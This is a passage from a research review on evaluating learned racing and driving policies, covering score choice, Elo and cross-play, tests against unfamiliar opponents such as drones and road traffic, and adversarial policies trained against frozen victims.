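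Suppose the five GT Sophy agents had spent 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 seconds in contact with other cars. The limit would be 9 seconds. An agent with 10 seconds would be placed last even if it had won, while the GT Sophy agent with 9 seconds would keep its place. Without that GT Sophy agent, the limit would have been 4 seconds. Because the limit is based on GT Sophy's own driving, it does not show that a human steward would accept 9 seconds of contact.

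With the actual limits, all ten agents from the full method passed, compared with only three of ten without human comments. Three of the full-method agents also placed better than GT Sophy on average, which the bias cannot explain because it works against the new agents.

Leaving out bad races is a bigger problem for measuring robustness. Ma and colleagues ranked races by performance and kept only the middle 50%, to reduce the effect of the built-in drivers' variable behaviour. Lee and colleagues also focus on the middle half in their main comparison. This is reasonable for estimating typical pace, but if a driver wrecks one race in five, all of those races would fall in the bottom quarter and be left out.

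### What each score counts

The simplest scores can be the same for very different results. Win rate, the share of races a driver finishes first, does not distinguish a close second place from a crash at the first corner. Race completion, the share of the race distance a driver covers, does distinguish them, but an average of 60% could mean that every race ended 60% of the way through, or that 40% of the races ended at the start and the rest went the full distance.

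In traffic, lap time depends on the opponents as well as the car. When Trumpp and colleagues sped up the opponents in an extra test, their policy's average lap time fell from 52.41 to 51.98 seconds because it lost less time behind the cars it was waiting to pass. The policy had not improved, and it crashed more often when it tried to overtake.

Overtaking success has no common definition. Imholz and colleagues divide successful passes by successful passes plus crashes, and RaceMOP's crash rate uses the same denominator. Abandoned attempts count as neither, so a driver can protect its score by attempting only easy passes. Baumann and colleagues count an overtake as completed if the faster car gets ahead at any time within the ten laps. After a collision, they put the cars back on the track with the offending car behind, and the race continues. They therefore count a crash followed by a clean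 pass as a success, while Imholz and colleagues would record one success and one failure.

Collision scores can count contacts, seconds in contact, or races that end in a crash. An at-fault score counts only the collisions that the tested driver caused. If a policy touches another car in 10 of 100 races, and in 7 of those the rival ran into the back of it, its collision rate is 10% and its at-fault rate is 3%. The at-fault rate is fairer to the driver, but it requires assigning blame, which GT Sophy's developers had trouble automating. A rule that always blames the car behind would reward an adversary for braking sharply in front of its victim. It seems safest to report both rates.

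The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose one driver wins half of its races and crashes in the other half. A more careful driver wins 30%, comes second in 65% and crashes in 5%. By win rate, the first driver is well ahead, at 50% to 30%. Now give 10 points for a win, 6 for second place and nothing for a crash:

$$\text{reckless: } 0.50 \times 10 = 5.0, \qquad \text{careful: } 0.30 \times 10 + 0.65 \times 6 = 6.9$$

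The careful driver now leads by 1.9 points a race. It leads whenever second place is worth more than about 3.1 points, because 0.65 × 3.1 makes up the 2 points it loses on wins. Both scores are valid, but a benchmark that counts only wins ranks the driver that crashes in half its races higher, and researchers who also use that benchmark to choose which policy to keep will keep that driver.

### Cross-play and Elo

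All of these scores depend on the opponents, so a natural next step is round-robin cross-play, in which every policy races every other one. The results fill a table with one row per policy, and each row's average and minimum are that policy's average and worst scores. A complete table also includes races between copies of the same policy, which were the most revealing races for the co-trained drones of Geles and colleagues.

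The table grows quickly. Ten policies make 45 pairs, or 55 with the copies, and each pair needs enough races for a reliable result. Researchers therefore often reduce it to one Elo rating per policy, a system that comes from chess. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After a race, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is A's expected score, and K sets the step size. Beating a stronger opponent therefore raises the rating more than beating a weaker one. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 91%. Fieni and colleagues required a new league member to have a 10-point lead, which is a weak requirement because it corresponds to an expected score of only 51.4%.

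Elo works well when strength is a single quantity, so that a driver that beats a strong rival will also beat a weak one. This condition fails if policy A wins 90% of its races against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 90% against A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% | 10% |

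Each policy wins half of its races overall, so with equal numbers of races all three should have equal ratings. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points. A fourth policy that won half of its races against each of the three would get the same rating, even though it is more robust because none of them reliably beats it.

The schedule also affects the ratings. If A and B race each other twice as often as the other pairs do, A collects more easy wins. The best-fit ratings then put A about 57 points above C, which implies that A should win 58% of its races against C, but it still wins only 10%. Cycles like this are quite plausible in racing, since simple self-play can follow one at a single narrow corner. A policy with a high Elo rating may therefore still have an opponent that nearly always beats it, and the full cross-play table can rule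 out such an opponent only among the policies it includes.

### Cooperating and competing cars in one study

*Mixed-Reality Digital Twins* (Samak, Samak and Krovi, 2024) studies both cooperative and competitive driving. It might look like the comparison of training objectives that the field lacks.

In the cooperative case, four small cars cross an intersection without traffic lights. Each receives the direction and distance of its goal and the relative position, heading and speed of the other three cars. All four share one policy, trained on their combined experience. A car gets a reward of 1 for crossing safely, a penalty of up to about 1 for colliding or leaving its lane, and a small continuous reward that grows as it nears its goal.

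In the competitive case, two F1TENTH cars race on a closed track. Each receives its own speed and 27 lidar distances, but no data from the other car. Each car has its own policy, which learns from its own experience and imitates five laps that a person drove. A car earns a reward of 0.01 for each of 19 checkpoints, 0.1 for a lap and 0.7 for a new best lap, plus a small reward for speed. If the cars collide, both lose 1.

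By the definitions used here, the racing cars that Samak and colleagues call "adversarial agents" are co-trained competitors. Neither car is rewarded when the other fails, and both receive the same penalty for a collision. No term in the reward depends on being ahead of the other car. The cars compete only for space on the track they share, but they still learned to block and overtake.

Such details differed in an earlier version of the work, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Autonomous Vehicles* (Samak, Samak and Krovi, 2023), which described a racing penalty for hitting the walls but none for hitting the other car. It reported no win rates. In an intersection task, a car trained among scripted cars crossed safely in most cases, but the success rate was significantly lower when all four cars were learning. This fits the suspicion that scripted traffic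 makes a test easier, though the scripted version was also more predictable because all the cars restarted together.

The 2024 study tested each method in 16 simulated and 16 real runs. In the real runs, one physical car drove in an open space while its digital copy met virtual cars on a virtual road or track. Real cars could not collide with each other, so this would also be a cheap way to test a policy against a hostile driver.

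The team trained policies with no, low or high domain randomisation, which adds noise and varies properties such as friction or tyre stiffness so that a policy does not rely on the simulator's exact behaviour. At the intersection, policies trained with low randomisation succeeded in up to 80% of runs. Those trained with none averaged a little over 45%, and those with high randomisation reached at most 40%. Of the three hand-written methods, the one that steers for the largest gap succeeded in under 30% of runs, and the other two in roughly 30% and 40%.

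The racing results were closer:

| Method | Win rate of each car |
|---|---|
| Learned, low randomisation | about 35–47% |
| Learned, no randomisation | about 30–45% |
| Learned, high randomisation | under 25% |
| Imitation of the human laps only | under 25% |
| Hand-written controller that steers for gaps and allows for the car's width | similar to learned with low randomisation |

The best learned policies therefore won about as often as a simple hand-written controller. They collected much more reward, about 60 to 75 points compared with 35 to 45, but only they had been trained to maximise it, so the win rate is the fairer comparison. With 16 runs, a single race changes a win rate by about 6 percentage points.

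The study does not state which policies raced each other. It gives a win rate for both cars under each method, so the same method probably drove both cars in a race. If so, the learned policies never raced the hand-written controllers, and the two win rates can add up to at most 100%. Where each car won under 25% of races, more than half of the races must then have had no winner, presumably because of crashes. The best policies' win rate of 47% would be close to 50%, the highest that both cars could reach at once. On this reading, the win rate mostly measures how often two similar policies can race without a crash that leaves no winner.

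The 80% at the intersection and the 47% on the track also cannot show whether cooperation or competition produces more robust drivers, because all four cars can cross an intersection successfully but only one of two can win a race. The two cases differ in their observations, rewards and learning methods too. Samak and colleagues say they made them different on purpose to show that their simulator could handle both.

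## What happens when the opponents are unfamiliar

A benchmark with fixed opponents cannot show how much a policy's score depends on them, so researchers keep the track and vehicle the same and change the other drivers. An unfamiliar opponent is one that the policy never trained with and that was not designed to defeat it. Such an opponent can be another learned policy, a scripted car or a person. The largest such experiment comes from drone racing, and the most detailed account of what goes wrong comes from road driving.

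### Five kinds of training in one pool

Geles and colleagues compared five ways of training a racing drone: solo training, independent learning, fictitious self-play, the league, and the same league with a simpler network. The league's opponents include frozen solo policies and independent learners. The full network summarises the rivals in a way that doesn't depend on their number or order. The simpler one receives a fixed list with room for ten rivals, with zeros in the empty places.

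For the main test, the team took four checkpoints from each method, 20 policies in all, and drew 1,000 line-ups of four drones from them. Each line-up raced 64 times in simulation from different starting positions, with all four drones at the same distance from the first gate, for a total of 64,000 races. In a separate test, each policy raced only copies of itself.

| Training | Average lap, mixed pool | Result in the mixed pool | Four copies of one policy |
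|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4.93 s | Failed to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent learners | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes than solo | About 60% completion |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
| League | 4.96 s | Highest completion of the five | About 90% completion |

The independent learners, which had avoided their co-trained opponents almost perfectly, lost the most when their opponents changed. Fictitious self-play lost about ten points when it raced the mixed pool instead of its own copies. The league policy had the best completion rate in that pool, and its caution made it only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the solo policies.

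The solo policies still took the largest share of first places. A drone that ignores its rivals flies the fastest line and wins whenever no other drone is in the way. League policies rarely came last and finished more consistently near the front. Geles and colleagues accept that the solo policies might have the advantage, despite their crashes, in a contest where only first place counts.

With most methods, drones crashed into other drones far more often than into gates or walls. The exception was the league policy with the simpler network, which hit gates more often than it hit rivals. It trained against the same kinds of opponent as the full league policy, so varied opponents weren't enough without a network that could take in information about them effectively.

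### More rivals than in training

A policy can also face an unfamiliar number of opponents. The drones trained in groups of at most four, but Geles and colleagues raced each policy against copies of itself in fields of up to eight. The fictitious self-play and league policies performed equally well with four drones. The league policy did better in larger fields, though its completion rate fell to 56% with eight drones.

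Averaged over all field sizes, the league policy crashed in 23.30% of cases and the solo policies in 77.99%, a reduction of about 70%. The solo policies are a weak baseline because they receive no information about other drones. Fictitious self-play is the more useful comparison, since those drones received information about their rivals and had trained to avoid them.

The 56% figure also combines two difficulties. Eight drones are more than the policy has practised with, and they are more crowded because they all head for a first gate 1.5 metres wide. A policy trained with eight drones from the start might crash nearly as often, so without one to compare, it is hard to say how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity.

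### Against a champion pilot

The same team raced the league policy on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. Schaepper knew the track from earlier experiments and had two hours of practice. All the drones were the same model, and a full race was three laps with 21 gates.

| Race | League policy's completion | Human pilot's completion |
|---|---|---|
| One drone against the pilot, 5 races | 100% | 53% |
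| Three drones against the pilot, 4 races | 92% | 58% |
| Two drones, no human, 3 races | 100% | – |
| Three drones, no human, 3 races | 100% | – |
| Four drones, no human, 3 races | 91% | – |

When flying alone, both the pilot and the policy completed every run, and their best flying laps were nearly equal at 5.19 and 5.10 seconds. However, the policy's best first lap in the time trials took 5.54 seconds, compared with 6.63 for the pilot, so the pilot usually spent the race behind. Schaepper reported that falling behind early forces a human pilot onto riskier lines. The recorded flights support this, as the pilot made increasingly aggressive attempts to catch up and often hit a gate or lost control.

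These races are good evidence that the policy can beat a very strong pilot without crashing, but weaker evidence that it can handle a human flying close to it, because a drone in front seldom has to avoid one behind it. Geles and colleagues themselves raise this objection about an earlier drone that led from start to finish in every race it completed. In these nine races, the pilot and a drone touched only once, in a one-against-one race. The pilot finished second in a race against three drones because two of the drones had hit each other.

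The pilot also flew by camera, while the policy received the position and speed of every drone from a motion-capture system. A pilot who got ahead at the start or deliberately slowed down in front of a gate would test the policy harder than one chasing it.

### How new were the opponents?

The test was large, at 64,000 simulated races, but eight of the 20 policies in its pool were solo policies or independent learners, and the league policy had trained against drones of both kinds. Four more came from the league method itself. Geles and colleagues do not say whether any individual policy appears in both the training league and the test pool. Even if none does, the league policy's training opponents were more like this pool than the fictitious self-play policy's were, which may explain some of the league policy's advantage.

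A stricter test would be to leave one kind of opponent out of the league during training and then race the policy against it. If a league policy trained without solo drones still did well against them, that would show that variety in training helps against unfamiliar kinds of opponents.

The results are also averages over line-ups, which can conceal a bad opponent. Suppose a policy completes 95% of the race against every line-up except those with one particular drone, where it completes 50%. If each race draws three different opponents from the other 19, that drone takes part in about one race in six:

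$$\tfrac{16}{19} \times 95 + \tfrac{3}{19} \times 50 \approx 88$$

The average is still 88%, but the worst score is at most 50%. Geles and colleagues break crashes down by what the drone hit but not by which opponent was present, so we can't determine the worst score from their results.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an adversary trained against the league policy, so the experiments support a claim only about typical opponents drawn from these five methods. The solo drones are aggressive in effect because they never give way, but they do not target other drones.

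### Losing to a weak rival

Skill is a poor predictor of how much trouble an unfamiliar opponent causes. Pasumarti and colleagues raced four drone policies against one another in every pairing, with 50 simulated races per pair on each of four track layouts. Two policies had trained alone and two with a rival. In each group, one policy received a dense reward, given continuously for getting closer to the next gate, and the other received a sparse reward, given mainly for passing gates and completing laps.

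The team's preferred policy was trained with a rival on the sparse reward. On the simpler track without obstacles, it won all 50 races against the dense solo policy but only 62% against the sparse solo policy, even though the dense solo policy was faster, with an average lap of 4.76 seconds against 5.29. The preferred policy also won only 66% of its races against the policy trained with a rival on the dense reward. Pasumarti and colleagues explain that in the races the preferred policy failed to win, the other drone had often flown into its drone or behaved erratically in ways that had not occurred in its training.

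The same thing happened with real drones, where each pair raced three times on the simpler track. The policy trained with a rival on the dense reward flew badly outside simulation and was too slow to challenge any opponent, but all three of its races against the preferred policy ended in draws. The preferred policy crashed twice while clearly ahead, and once at the start as both drones rushed for the same gate.

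Those draws pulled its average win rate down to that of the dense solo policy, which it had outperformed in their direct races. Three races per pair is very few, but the crashes are informative because their cause was visible. A weak drone caused more trouble than a strong one because it flew in an unusual way. A test that collects only the best available opponents could miss this problem. GT Sophy's developers had a similar experience with people who brake early.

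### Passing cars that help

Unfamiliar opponents can also be easier than familiar ones. Steiner and colleagues trained their model car against four scripted cars that steer for the widest gap, on 24 simulated tracks made from six layouts at four widths. They then tested it on a new track against the scripted car, a car trained alone, and a copy of itself. They ran the solo-trained car through the same tests.

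In simulation, the car trained with opponents passed in 88% of attempts and the car trained alone in 55%. No attempt ran out of time, so the remaining 12% and 45% were all crashes. Both cars had the same speed advantage, so the difference came from what they had learned.

On a real track, the car trained with opponents succeeded in 87% of its attempts to overtake, compared with 56% for the solo-trained car and 44% for the scripted gap-follower. Each had one lap to overtake, starting two or three metres behind. The team had to lower the attacking car's top speed to 1.5 metres per second because of delays in its steering. They held the rival to half that speed, 0.75 metres per second, which made it a slower opponent than in most of the F1TENTH tests.

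All three cars did better against the learned rivals than against the scripted gap-follower. For the car trained with opponents, the hardest of the three rivals was therefore the one it had trained against. Steiner and colleagues saw on the track that this was because the learned rivals also moved to avoid a collision as the attacking car came alongside, whereas the gap-follower did not.

A policy can pass an opponent that makes room even if it hasn't left enough room itself. The result still shows that the car learned more than the habits of one scripted opponent, since it could also pass two others. But the learned rivals made room, and Steiner and colleagues leave tests against cars that actively block for future work.

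### Road traffic that drives differently

Road driving offers a larger choice of opponents, because researchers already simulate traffic in several ways. The simulated cars compete for space as they head to their own destinations, but they do not try to beat anyone. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced BehaviorBench, which tests one driver among eight kinds of traffic. Each test starts from a moment in recorded human traffic. The harder of the benchmark's two sets contains 1,000 scenes selected for features such as crossing paths, near-collisions and dense traffic.

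Each scene gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-F)(1-O)\,G\,(0.2\,C + 0.5\,A + 0.3\,M)$$

*F* is 1 if the driver causes a collision, *O* is 1 if it leaves the road, and *G* is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0. The last bracket measures driving quality using comfort (*C*), alignment with the lane (*A*) and closeness to the middle of the lane (*M*), each between 0 and 1. The whole score is zero if the driver causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

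In its own traffic, the benchmark's self-play policy reaches its goal in about 97% of the scenes but scores only about 60 out of 100, because it doesn't drive smoothly and wanders in its lane. Its averages there are roughly *C* = 0.25, *A* = 0.77 and *M* = 0.63, and a successful drive with those values scores about 0.62.

That policy trained with PPO, with one network controlling every car and a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues compared it with four other drivers, which they call planners:

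- IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, follows its lane and sets its acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the car ahead.
- PDM simulates 15 versions of that rule at different target speeds and picks the best. It cannot change lanes.
- SMART is a neural network that imitates recorded human driving.
- The hybrid uses PDM unless all 15 of its options fail, and then chooses among actions that the PPO policy suggests.

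The same IDM, PPO and SMART drivers also serve as traffic. Another kind of traffic replays the recorded human cars exactly, regardless of what the tested car does. The other four kinds come from a single network that takes its reward weights as input, and different weights produce aggressive, normal or cautious driving, or a mixture of the three.

| Traffic | IDM | PDM | SMART | PPO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
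| PPO | 20.61 | 29.23 | 33.84 | 59.45 | 73.98 |
| SMART | 15.74 | 30.44 | 36.76 | 47.23 | 62.90 |
| Aggressive | 11.22 | 20.76 | 23.68 | 46.47 | 53.21 |
| IDM | 15.11 | 24.11 | 28.13 | 45.08 | 57.10 |
| Normal | 7.95 | 14.02 | 18.77 | 42.57 | 46.98 |
| Mixture | 7.76 | 12.69 | 14.92 | 42.57 | 44.88 |
| Cautious | 5.36 | 8.42 | 9.96 | 40.14 | 39.10 |
| Replayed human | 12.17 | 20.68 | 38.29 | 37.07 | 52.37 |

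The PPO planner scores highest when it drives among copies of itself. Its score drops by 14 points among rule-based IDM cars and by 22 among replayed human traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents.

The scores alone do not fully establish this, because PPO traffic is easier for the other planners too. Moving from IDM to PPO traffic raises the PPO planner's score by 32%, but it raises the IDM planner's by 36%, even though that planner was not trained with other agents. One likely reason is that PPO cars reach their goals quickly and the simulator then removes them, which leaves the road emptier.

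Collision rates are better evidence. In one set of detailed results, the PPO planner caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes among PPO cars and in 4.0% among IDM cars, an eightfold increase. SMART's rate also rose about fourfold, from 3.5% to 14.3%, so some of the increase reflects how well PPO cars avoid collisions. But the PPO planner's increase was about twice as large as SMART's, and the rates for the IDM and PDM planners changed much less.

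More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the PPO planner saved over 100 billion steps of driving experience. The collision rate was close to zero among PPO cars throughout, but stayed about ten times as high among IDM cars, with no steady improvement. A second planner, trained with a more detailed reward that included comfort and lane-keeping, showed an even larger gap.

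The PPO planner caused collisions in 21.2% of the scenes with replayed traffic. This low score does not necessarily show that it cannot handle human driving styles, because replayed cars do not react to the tested car. If the tested car reaches a junction two seconds earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed car will carry on as though the junction were empty.

SMART traffic helps separate the two explanations because it reacts and was the most humanlike traffic in the study's realism tests. The PPO planner scored 47.23 in this traffic, with collisions in 4.6% of scenes. Most of the planner's trouble in replayed traffic therefore probably comes from cars that cannot respond, not from the way people drive.

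### Why cautious traffic is harder

The strangest result in the table is that the PPO planner scored 46.47 among aggressive drivers and only 40.14 among cautious ones. One would expect careful cars to be easier to share a road with. The detailed results, whose totals differ slightly from the averages in the table, show where the points went:

| What happened to the PPO planner | Among aggressive cars | Among cautious cars |
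|---|---|---|
| Reached its goal | 79.3% | 69.6% |
| Caused a collision | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Left the road | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| None of these | 16.1% | 23.0% |

The last row is 100% minus the other rows. It mostly consists of scenes where the car ran out of time, plus any collisions that were not its fault. It accounts for about seven points of the ten-point drop in goal completion, so the main problem seems to be getting stuck.

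The cautious cars' settings make this plausible. They lose reward for driving above 10 metres per second, or whenever they are on course to reach the car ahead within eight seconds. They queue at junctions and leave long gaps. In a three-second stretch of one scene, a cautious car stood still at the entrance to a junction that the recorded human entered at once. Such a wait also delays any car behind.

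Every other planner also did worse among cautious cars, and most of them lost proportionally more. PDM's score fell by 59%, from 20.76 to 8.42, while the PPO planner's fell by 14%. PDM cannot change lanes, so it cannot get around a car that will not move, which the PPO planner can sometimes do. Cautious traffic is the only kind in which the PPO planner scores higher than the hybrid, although the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs.

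Familiarity may explain some of the rest. In training, the PPO planner's partners had a fairly low penalty for collisions, no speed limit and no reason to keep a long gap. The aggressive cars have similar settings, with a speed limit of 45 metres per second and a gap threshold of one second, so aggressive traffic is closer to what the planner trained with. The planner may have learned to drive as if the car ahead will pull away, and so hit it when it hesitates. The benchmark counts hitting a stationary car as the moving driver's fault. This would fit the rise in collisions from 3.6% to 5.1%, though nobody has checked what caused them.

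Giving the planner more time in each scene would help to show whether it struggles among timid cars because they slow the traffic or because their behaviour is unfamiliar. If it then reached its goal as often as it does among aggressive cars, slow traffic was the problem. Collisions that persisted would suggest that unfamiliar behaviour was the cause. Either way, a benchmark cannot leave out timid opponents on the assumption that aggressive ones are harder.

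### Expecting others to give way

Cautious traffic causes trouble for self-play drivers by waiting, but these drivers can also get into trouble when the other car doesn't wait. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. They concluded that the policies rely too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

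The clearest evidence comes from a test of 63 scenes at junctions and roundabouts. In each, one car arrived along the main road and another from a side road, where a line marked where it should give way. Both cars ran the same policy, and they would have collided if neither had slowed down. They avoided each other every time, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one scene.

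The two cars evidently had some other way of deciding, which worked because both used it. Two cars can learn the same kind of convention at a narrow corner. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to stop. If the policy pulled out from the side road as it does with a copy of itself, it would depend on the human to brake.

Tests in other kinds of traffic give some support. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures in a simulator where IDM controlled the other cars. In 14% of them, a car ahead or coming from the side braked and the policy hit it. In another 11%, the policy moved into an occupied lane and the other car ran into it. We would expect both from a driver that counts on others to keep moving or make room, but together they make up only a quarter of the failures. About a third involved the edge of the road, and in a fifth, another car had appeared in front of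 or on top of the policy's car at the start.

In CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, the policy became blocked in 17% of scenes. In some of these, its car pulled out to pass another and met an oncoming car. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. Two copies of the policy that had trained together would probably have learned to resolve this, but the simulator's own car had no way to do so.

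The training data show how much a careful driver depends on the others. Each car in training had a randomly chosen penalty for collisions between 0 and 1, and 49% of collisions involved at least one car with a penalty below 0.1. If pairs form at random, such cars should appear in about 19% of pairs:

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

A pair with at least one careless car was about four times as likely to collide as a pair without one. When one car was careless, the other car's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a driver can do only a limited amount to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation. This also limits any policy facing a hostile driver, since it will be unable to avoid some collisions on its own.

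Their conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on several pieces of indirect evidence because they did not directly compare cooperative and uncooperative traffic. Some of the policies' failures were also unrelated to other drivers, such as driving around a red light through the oncoming lane.

### A case where new partners made no difference

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for conventions and found no sign of them. Its method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston. It then adapts the policy to another city, such as Singapore, by self-play on the new city's map, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitated driving. In Singapore, adaptation raised the share of cars that reached their goals from 42% to over 90%.

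The team repeated the training five times with different random seeds and then paired the resulting policies in every combination. Mixed pairs did about as well as policies paired with themselves. They would have done worse if each training run had settled on its own conventions. At the Singapore checkpoint with the highest success rate, cars reached their goals in 94.3% of cases with either kind of pairing. Across 48 checkpoints and three pairs of cities, the two averages never differed by more than half a percentage point.

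Wang and colleagues also tested the adapted policies among replayed human traffic. Success rates fell, which they attribute to merges and other manoeuvres that rely on a response from the other car. BehaviorBench likewise found replayed traffic harder, but in Wang and colleagues' test the adapted policies still did far better than the original ones.

Wang and colleagues point to the imitated policy to explain why these policies worked with unfamiliar partners when the independently trained drones did not. All five runs started from the imitated policy and were penalized for deviating from it, so they had little freedom to develop different behavior. The partners in this test were therefore similar to each other, even though they came from separate runs.

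The difference in training also matters for conventions, because NOMAD uses one network for every car. Each policy has therefore always trained with copies of itself, which the independently trained drones never did. Roads also have fixed conventions for many situations where a racetrack has none. Cars drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, but the map includes the direction of traffic, so every training run can learn the same convention for each city.

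The test traffic was also light. The median scene had three vehicles, and typically only half of them were moving at the start. Even before adaptation, only 3.9% of drives in Singapore involved a collision, while 36.0% involved leaving the road. Adaptation cut the share that left the road to 0.9%. The policies therefore mostly gained the ability to follow unfamiliar roads and reach their goals in time, which depends much less on other drivers.

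NOMAD's result shows that self-play need not produce habits that fail with new partners, but it doesn't show that its policies would cope with unfamiliar drivers in heavy traffic. That could be tested by running the same five policies in mixed pairs on BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, where cars have to negotiate for space and different conventions would be more likely to cause a crash.

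## Training one adversary against a fixed driver

An adversary is a driver trained to make the tested policy fail, whereas the unfamiliar drivers in these tests were pursuing their own goals and any trouble they caused was accidental. Researchers hold the tested policy, which they call the victim, fixed while they train the adversary, then measure how far the victim's score drops.

### How the attack works

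Freezing the victim's policy makes the victim part of the adversary's environment, like the track. The race is then a single-agent problem, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can train the adversary. Researchers use the same simplification to estimate exploitability. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

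The researcher next chooses the adversary's reward. In a game with a winner and a loser, a reward for winning is enough. A driving reward is harder to design because the adversary can crash too. On a simulated highway, *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) gave the adversary 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both did, and −1 if only the adversary did. *ARC* (2021) put the adversary directly in front of the victim and rewarded it more as the gap between them shrank.

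These numbers affect which attack training will find. Suppose an adversary on the highway can always ram the victim, which earns 0.5. It can also use a trick that makes the victim crash alone in 40% of attempts and otherwise does nothing, which earns 0.4 on average. Training will favour ramming, even though making the victim crash alone earns more than a double crash. It would favour the trick only if a double crash earned less than 0.4.

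After training, the researcher compares the victim's scores with and without the adversary. An ordinary opponent should replace the adversary in the second case, or the test will also measure the effect of adding a car. The choice of score also matters. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), a learned driver that completed 99.2% of its lane changes in ordinary traffic crashed in 90.6% of runs among adversarial cars. A rule-based driver crashed much less, but it usually got stuck instead of completing the lane change, which crash rate alone doesn't show.

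The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but it does need a simulator and a copy of the victim that it can run millions of times. Attacks that alter the victim's inputs, such as the one in *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), require much more access. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes even less access than usual. Its adversaries see only part of the scene and don't know the victim's reward, so they learn from visible signs of failure, namely damage to the victim and delays to its task.

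A racing team would still find it hard to attack a rival this way, since teams have no reason to share their policies. The attack is probably most practical for a policy's own developers, who can easily run it.

### Losing to an opponent that can't stand up

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that another team had trained to play two-player games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another guards the goal. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots called Ants. The attacked policies had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

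The team trained each adversary with PPO for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The team trained five adversaries against each victim, kept the best, and ran 1,000 games for each pairing. Keeping the best of five is reasonable here because one successful attacker is enough to show that a weakness exists, though it would inflate an estimate of how well a typical attacker performs.

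In the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up, instead dropping to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than the best ordinary opponent did. The adversary also did poorly in the Ant version of sumo.

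An adversary that can't stand is not winning through general skill. Another possible explanation is that its victims fail against any unfamiliar opponent. To test this, the victims were matched against opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's success there. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, so some of the adversary's success in that game may come from victims that struggle with almost any unfamiliar opponent.

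The other possibility is that the adversary was physically in the way. The team therefore built a "masked" runner, whose input always showed the opponent in the same typical starting position instead of its actual position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Hiding the opponent made the runner worse against a normal blocker but nearly unbeatable against the adversary. The same adversary lay on the ground whether or not the runner could see it, so the runner's improvement came from not seeing it. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victim's network, which differed slightly more from normal play when the victim faced the adversary than when it faced an opponent moving at random.

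A racing car can't be protected by hiding its rivals from it, because it has to see them to avoid them. However, a racing adversary may control less of what its victim observes. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers they observe. A humanoid's joints supply 24 of these numbers and an Ant's supply 15, which would fit the weaker attacks on Ants. A rival car's position, heading and speed supply only a handful. The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is thin because an Ant differs from a humanoid in other ways too. For example, its four legs presumably make it less likely to fall over.

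### The second adversary

The team then retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. Another runner, which trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker at random, kept more of its old skill, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining.

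Gleave and colleagues then froze each retrained runner and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they also beat the original runner, which they had never trained against. They won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it. Retraining had apparently fixed the weakness that the first adversary exploited but left another one. A retrained policy therefore needs to be tested against a newly trained adversary, because a good score against the old one may mean only that the policy has learned to beat that opponent.

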